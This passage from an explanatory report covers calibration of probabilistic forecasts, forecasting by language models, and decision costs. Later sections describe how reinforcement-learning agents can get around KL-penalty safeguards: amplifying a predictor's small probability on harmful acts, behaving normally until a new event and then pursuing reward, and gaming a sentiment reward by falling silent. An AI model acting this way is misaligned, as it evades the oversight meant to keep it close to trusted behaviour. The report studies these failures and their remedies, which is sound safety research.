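Forecasters can correct some of these errors without retraining the model, by relabelling each predicted percentile to match the share of past outcomes below it. Platt scaling does this with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $q$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ come from past forecasts and outcomes. The number $a$ raises or lowers all the probabilities. If $b$ is above 1, the correction pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and if it is below 1, it pulls them towards one half. Isotonic recalibration is more flexible and allows any curve that never decreases.

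*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted recalibration corrections to the earliest 20% of forecasts in each series and tested them on the rest. Isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by 19%. A single correction shifts every step in the same direction, so if early intervals are too wide and late ones too narrow, it improves one group and worsens the other. The researchers proved that no single correction can bring the step-by-step error below half of the original difference between the step-by-step and pooled errors. The corrections worked better, reducing the pooled error by 67%, when the researchers chose the fitting data at random from the whole period, but that requires later data that a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

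The choice of method matters more for rare events. The table shows, for four models, the average error in how often outcomes fell below the 1st and 99th percentiles.

| Correction | Levels used for fitting | Error at 1% | Error at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Isotonic | 10% to 90% | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| Platt | 10% to 90% | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| Isotonic | 1% to 99% | 0.019 | 0.017 |
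| Platt | 1% to 99% | 0.031 | 0.022 |

Isotonic recalibration fitted only to the levels from 10% to 90% has no information about the tails. It treats the 1st percentile like the 10th, which made the tail errors larger than with no correction. Platt scaling extends its line into the tails and roughly halved the errors there. This works only if the errors in the tails follow the same line as those in the centre, and they may not, as the corrected ensemble in the heat study shows. With tail data, isotonic recalibration did best, but its error at the 1% level was still nearly twice the 1% target.

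### A weather network with very narrow intervals

Overconfidence was far more extreme in a student project at ETH Zürich. In *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling*, Passos (2026) used log loss to train a network to turn coarse temperature maps of Switzerland into detailed ones. The network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each place. Across four versions, the 90% intervals contained between 16.5% and 20% of outcomes. Typical errors were about 8.7 times the predicted standard deviation.

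These figures conflict with the project's training results. A network whose errors are typically 8.7 times its predicted standard deviation would have an average log loss of more than 30 nats, because log loss grows with the square of that ratio. But the version trained on ten years of data had a log loss of about −0.25 on held-out days, which is what a normal distribution of roughly the right width would give.

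A mistake in the units would explain the conflict. The network works in rescaled temperatures, and its average error was about 0.14 in those units, or 1.31 °C, so one rescaled unit is about 9 °C. If the evaluation compared errors in degrees with standard deviations in rescaled units, calibrated intervals would look about nine times too narrow. The 16.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that training with log loss makes networks overconfident. The predicted standard deviations were still larger where the errors were larger, with a correlation of 0.74.

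### Language models as forecasters of world events

Language models can also forecast elections, economic data and other events that don't have a long series of past values. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 language models 464 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' training data ended. Each model received short summaries of relevant news articles and made five forecasts per question, which Lu combined.

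OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135. Most of the other models scored between 0.139 and 0.207. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. Metaculus paid people with strong forecasting records to answer some of the same questions, and they did significantly better than the best models. The newest model in the test dates from June 2025.

The prompt greatly affected the scores. o3's score worsened to 0.199 when Lu asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, instead of asking for a probability directly. Most other models also did worse with the script prompt.

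Brier scores also depend on how informative the forecasts are, so these results don't show whether the models were calibrated. According to Lu, language models of the GPT-3 generation were overconfident and favoured very high and very low probabilities.

Studies of later models disagree on whether they are overconfident. KalshiBench (2025), a test with 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, found systematic overconfidence in all five models tested. The developers of AIA Forecaster, a forecasting system based on language models, report instead that models tend to hedge towards 50%. Both findings may be right, because the direction of the error can depend on the questions, the prompt and how many forecasts are combined. Averaging several forecasts, for instance, moves the result away from 0% and 100%.

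Hedging greatly inflates the forecast probabilities of rare events. Suppose a model's log-odds are always half of what they should be. It then gives 75% to events that happen 90% of the time, which is a moderate error. But it gives 9% to events that happen 1% of the time, which is about nine times too high. Platt scaling with $b = 2$ would correct both forecasts exactly.

The same correction makes forecasts worse if the model wasn't hedging. If its forecasts of 9% and 75% were already right, Platt scaling with $b = 2$ would change them to 1% and 90%, raising the expected Brier score by about 0.007 and 0.023 respectively. In a November 2026 test, correcting for hedging made the Brier score worse. Forecasters therefore need to estimate $b$ from recent forecasts by the same model on similar questions, and a value that suited an earlier model may be wrong for a newer one.

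A good Brier score gives almost no information about how accurate a language model's probabilities are for very unlikely events. If a model gives 1% to events that happen 0.1% of the time, its expected score on those questions rises by only 0.00008. The standard error of o3's score in Lu's test was about 0.01, more than 100 times as large. It works better to count how many of the events given low probabilities happen, and 500 forecasts at 1% would usually be enough to detect a tenfold overestimate like this one.

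## What these errors do to decisions

A wrong probability affects a decision only if the correct one would have led to a different action, so the size of an error doesn't by itself determine how much harm it does. For example, assigning a 1% probability to floods that happen 0.1% of the time barely changes a Brier score, but it can determine whether someone pays for a flood barrier.

### The cost-loss rule

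Suppose protection against an event costs $C$, and the event causes a loss of $L$ without protection. If protection prevents the whole loss, it is worth paying for when the event's probability exceeds

$$\frac{C}{L}.$$

With a cost of 10,000 and a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold is 1%. If the true probability of a flood is 0.5% but a model forecasts 2%, an owner who follows the rule pays 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of 5,000. If the true probability is 3% and the forecast is 0.5%, the owner does nothing and faces an expected loss of 30,000, which spending 10,000 would have prevented. The table also includes two errors that have no effect.

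| True probability | Forecast | Action | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | Protect | 5,000 |
| 3% | 0.5% | Do nothing | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | Do nothing | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | Protect | 0 |

The last two forecasts are nine and ten times too high, but the right probability would have led to the same action. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a general form of this result. In the flood example, an error costs $|pL - C|$ if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. When the true probability is 0.5%, a forecast of 90% therefore costs no more than a forecast of 2%.

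Over-forecasting wastes at most the 10,000 cost of protection per case, while under-forecasting can cost up to 990,000 if the event is nearly certain. The difference is much smaller for rare events. Ignoring a 2% risk costs 10,000 more on average than protecting against it, the same amount wasted by protecting against an impossible event.

The rule also assumes that the owner cares only about average costs. If a flood would bankrupt the owner, it may be sensible to pay for protection at a lower probability. People buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout for the same reason. If protection prevents only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 2%.

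### Decision calibration

People who act at different probability thresholds often use the same forecast. In Gopalan and Hu's example, they use a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party indoors or turn off the sprinklers. Gopalan and Hu show that forecasts of a yes-or-no event are perfectly calibrated exactly when taking them at face value is, on average, the best way for everyone to use them, however they value the possible outcomes. This condition compares only ways of using the same forecasts, so the climatological forecaster, which always predicts the event's long-run frequency, also meets it.

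*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduced calibration decision loss, which measures how far a model falls short of this standard. It is the most that anyone could lose on average by acting on the forecasts as if they were correct, with all payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. It is never more than twice the expected calibration error (ECE), but it can be far smaller. If a model always forecasts 50% and the event happens 55% of the time, the loss can reach 0.10. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100% and are all 5 points too high, the loss is only about 0.0025, because the error moves few forecasts across any one decision threshold.

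The scaling can make costly errors about rare events look negligible. In the flood example, the owner who protects needlessly loses 5,000. Dividing by the largest possible loss turns this into 0.005, even though the owner is paying double.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed decision calibration, which asks only for the accuracy that a given set of decisions needs. Let $\delta$ be a rule that picks an action from the forecast, and $\ell$ the loss from that action and the outcome. The forecasts are decision calibrated if

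$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Y, \delta)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, \delta)]$$

for every loss and rule in the set, where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real outcome. People whose losses are in the set can then work out in advance how much they will lose on average. They also can't do better by using a rule designed for another loss in the set.

For a rule of protecting whenever the forecast exceeds 1%, it is enough that the average forecast matches the frequency of the event both among cases with forecasts above 1% and among the rest. Errors can still cancel within each group. Suppose half the unprotected cases have a forecast of 0.3% and a true frequency of 1.2%, while the other half have a forecast of 0.9% and a true frequency of zero. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.6%, so the forecasts meet this condition for the unprotected group, even though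 the first half needed protection.

Decision calibration, the weaker requirement, makes the biggest difference when there are many possible outcomes. The number of cases needed for distribution calibration can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially if people choose among a limited number of actions. Their method repeatedly finds the way of dividing forecasts among actions that gives the largest average errors, then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error.

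One test of recalibration used real photographs and diagnoses of skin lesions, with a network that assigned probabilities to seven diagnoses and was about 90% accurate. A simulated hospital used these probabilities to decide whether to treat each patient. The simulation assigned a high loss to leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss to treating a benign one. Over random splits of the data, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss estimated from the network's probabilities. After recalibration, the two almost matched. On 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, recalibration greatly improved the estimates of the loss but reduced the loss itself only slightly.

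### Rare outputs in a billion queries

An output with a probability of one in a million appears about 1,000 times in a billion queries. A developer who tests 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of seeing it. If it never appears in those tests, its probability could still plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 occurrences in a billion queries.

Dorman and colleagues warn that widely used language models will produce outputs that were almost impossible to observe in testing. They cite Google's figure of roughly $10^{15}$ tokens processed per month by its Gemini models. If each exchange takes about 1,000 tokens, that is a trillion exchanges, and a one-in-a-million output would appear a million times a month.

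A larger number of queries doesn't by itself change the cost-loss comparison. Suppose an output causes a loss of 1,000 once in a million queries, and a filter that prevents it costs 0.002 per query. The expected loss is 0.001 per query, so the filter costs twice what it saves, however many queries there are. This reasoning fails when a single occurrence would be intolerable, because the chance of at least one occurrence grows with the number of queries. An output with a probability of one in a billion per query has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion queries.

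Knowing the failure rate accurately also matters more at scale. A team that can investigate 1,000 incidents a month may cope with a one-in-a-million failure across a billion monthly queries, but not with one ten times as common. Dorman and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to the much larger set that a deployed model receives.

### Searching for the highest score

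So far the model's errors have appeared as often as its probabilities imply. A system that searches the model's outputs for the one with the highest score can make them far more common. Suppose a language model gives a nonsensical answer a probability of one in 10,000, and a faulty scoring program rates that answer above all others. The chance that the system returns the nonsense depends on how many samples it draws before choosing the highest-scoring one:

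| Samples drawn | Chance of returning the nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, has a similar effect. Developers of language models often limit this effect with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the model they started from. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model's outputs close to ordinary human text, where the reward is more likely to be reliable.

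Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this safeguard has a gap. A predictor trained on the behaviour of trusted people doesn't know enough to rule out every act those people would never take, so it must give those acts some probability. The penalty measures the agent's distance from the predictor, not from the people, so the agent can exploit this extra probability.

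Their simplest example has two outcomes. Suppose trusted people never take a harmful act, the predictor gives it a probability of 1%, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. Write $\tau$ for the trusted people, $\beta$ for the predictor and $\pi$ for the agent. The divergences are:

| Divergence | Value in nats | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{KL}(\tau \,\Vert\, \beta)$ | 0.01 | how well the predictor has learned |
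| $\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \beta)$ | 0 | what the penalty sees |
| $\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$ | infinite | how far the agent is from the trusted people |

The predictor is close to the people, and the agent matches the predictor exactly, yet the agent does something the people never do. Training with log loss makes the divergence of the people from the predictor small, and the penalty controls the divergence of the agent from the predictor, but neither limits the divergence of the agent from the people.

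In this example the agent only copies the predictor's error, but an agent with a larger KL allowance can amplify it. Taking the harmful act half the time uses 1.6 nats, and always taking it uses $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the predictor had given the act a probability of one in a billion, always taking it would use 20.7 nats. The number of nats grows with the logarithm of the improbability, so an agent may be able to amplify even a very small excess within its allowance.

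This can happen with a calibrated predictor too. In the earlier example with 100 candidate events, even the best forecasts gave some probability to the ninety that never happen, and an agent could pick one of those.

### The theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealised Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all the computable explanations of people's behaviour. Each explanation is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its prior probability. They show that when something simple happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the predictor. The limit on the policy's KL divergence from the predictor depends on the lengths of the programs needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, plus a small constant.

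The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that describes how the trusted people behave.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the new event, then pursues the highest reward. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, its prior probability is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
3. Before the event, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can change their relative probabilities.
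4. When the event happens, the reward-seeking programs therefore hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's belief. An agent can switch to that behaviour for a total cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

If $\Delta$ were 30, the predictor would assign reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the agent could adopt that behaviour for the rest of its existence using about 21 nats of its allowance in total. An agent could also behave exactly like the predictor until such an event occurs, keeping its whole allowance for afterwards.

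More data on trusted behaviour helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in the second month.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could move 1% of its probability onto the highest-scoring act, even if people never take that act and the predictor models them perfectly. A KL limit would rule the act out in that case, because putting any probability on it would make the divergence infinite.

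### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a separate program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1 as the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the predictor. The agent's network could use at most 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence in total per conversation. The researchers ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

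With an allowance of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so silence on both sides gave a steady reward. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agents couldn't make silence as reliable, but they used most of their allowance moving towards it.

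GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher named first, with margins of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Most of the agents' KL divergence from Mixtral came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies stayed about as common with a 10-nat limit and became more common with a 20-nat limit. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

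The experiment shows that a modest KL allowance can lead to strange and unwanted behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the predictor's excess probability was responsible. An agent allowed 10 nats of KL divergence can always do something to which the predictor assigns a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, but they did not measure this. If that many did, an agent limited to 10 nats from a perfect predictor could learn the same silence.

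A stronger test would use an artificial source as the trusted party, so researchers could compute the agent's divergence from both the source and the predictor. The artificial language that LeBrun and colleagues built would be suitable, and their trained models gave ill-formed strings too much probability.

### Objections to the argument

The theorem is about a predictor that nobody can build, since no computer can run every program. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that if careful and open-minded reasoning fails in this way, better machine-learning systems might too. The experiment also doesn't confirm the theory's claim that strategies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward.

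Neural networks can be overconfident in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots by predicting a normal distribution over actions. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted variance shrank almost to zero when it should have grown. The KL penalty for a given departure from the predicted action is inversely proportional to that variance, so reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 makes the penalty 10,000 times larger.

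The agents in those experiments stayed too close to poor predictions, and learning was slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and the agents learned much better. These experiments measured harm from an overconfident distribution, although only to simulated robots. Cohen and colleagues fear the reverse, so the direction of the danger depends on how the predictor behaves in unfamiliar situations.

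Training may also never find a low-penalty strategy that exists. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with 400 training runs on short text puzzles in which the usual tool had stopped working. Whether a model learned to use the other tool depended on how often it would succeed with that tool in its own attempts, which the researchers could calculate from the base model before training. An act with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million attempts, so this kind of training would probably never reinforce it. The act's rarity gives less protection if a series of smaller rewarded steps leads to it, or if the system plans explicitly instead of learning from its own samples.

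One commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* wrote that the approach works until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that rewards can apply more widely than examples of behaviour. People can recognise a cure for malaria as a success even if none of them would have thought of the steps it took. Cohen and colleagues agree that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what it achieves.

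### Asking for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations remain:

| Act | First explanation | Second explanation | Third explanation | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
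| B | 30% | 40% | 15% | 28.3% | 15% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 75%, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining 25% probability. The pessimistic predictor rules out act C, whereas an ordinary Bayesian predictor would use the average and leave C a 1.7% probability, which an agent could amplify.

If the true explanation is in the set, the pessimistic predictor never gives an act more probability than the trusted people do. Any agent within a given KL distance of the predictor is then also within that distance of the people, which closes the gap in the two-outcome example. A wide enough set contains the true explanation with high probability, but widening the set also leads to more requests for help.

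Those requests become rarer over time. Cohen and others showed earlier that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all future steps, is finite. If that sum were 1, for example, the agent's chance of asking could be 10% or more on at most 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that some such assumption about the people is necessary. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense.

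Nobody has tested the pessimistic predictor on a language model, because computing it exactly is impossible and no good approximation exists. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible. If every network overestimates the same probability, the lowest estimate is still too high.

### Other tests of KL penalties

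A KL penalty can fail even if the predictor is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied rewards that equal the true value of an output plus an error. Suppose a worthless output has a probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.1% adds about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can gain arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, without improving the true value. With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, a weak enough penalty can lead to outputs of very high true value.

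The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed. The best-scoring text they could find for one of them was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. They warn that future rewards could have heavier tails and that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

KL penalties also gave weak protection in later experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a smaller judge and checked the results with a stronger one. As training continued, the smaller judge's scores rose while the stronger judge's fell. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to much the same behaviour as no penalty. The test doesn't show whether excess probability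 in the starting model contributed, since a faulty judge could produce this result on its own.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models can also reduce the problem. Both methods address errors in the reward, but not errors in the predictor.

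The penalty can also stop training from removing bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with any KL penalty, once bad outputs are rare enough, making them rarer lowers the average return, which includes the penalty. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a positive factor that depends on its reward, so no output's probability falls to zero. Suppose a bad output has an original probability of one in 10,000 and scores 5 points below everything else. With a penalty weight of 1, its probability falls to about 1/150 of the original, so it would still appear about 670 times in a billion queries.

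### Harm outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that miscalibrated probabilities of rare events have made real decisions worse. Several studies measured the errors on real data but did not follow any decisions based on those probabilities.

Andersen and colleagues found that balancing the training data made one model of undiagnosed diabetes forecast odds about 31 times too high. A clinic that referred patients at a forecast risk of 10% would refer people whose true risk was as low as about 0.4%. The 0.4% figure is a calculation that assumes the same shift for every patient. The study did not examine referrals. A city that acted on the physics-based ensemble's probabilities of record heat in 2022 would have prepared too rarely, but Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with temperatures and did not examine what any city did.

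In insurance, the case for harm rests on reasoning rather than measured losses. Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how often losses will exceed a given size and to set prices. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, proposes generating the storms for these models with neural weather models, but warns that neural weather models may smooth out extremes and understate peak intensity. If a storm that costs 1 billion had a true annual probability of 1% and the model gave 0.5%, the insurer would estimate the expected annual loss at 5 million instead of 10 million. Gao proposes correcting the intensities at a later stage, but the published test only generates 50 years of weather and does not validate the results against insurance losses.

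Cohen and colleagues remark that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions, even with enormous datasets. They offer this as an analogy to their theorem and give no crash data. None of the studies described so far measured harm from a miscalibrated rare-event probability in driving or finance, though such harm may have occurred.

Such harm is hard to document. An investigator would need the probability the model gave, the threshold at which someone would have acted, and enough similar cases to show that the probability was wrong. A forecast of 0.5% may have been right even if a flood followed, because a flood should follow about one in 200 such forecasts.
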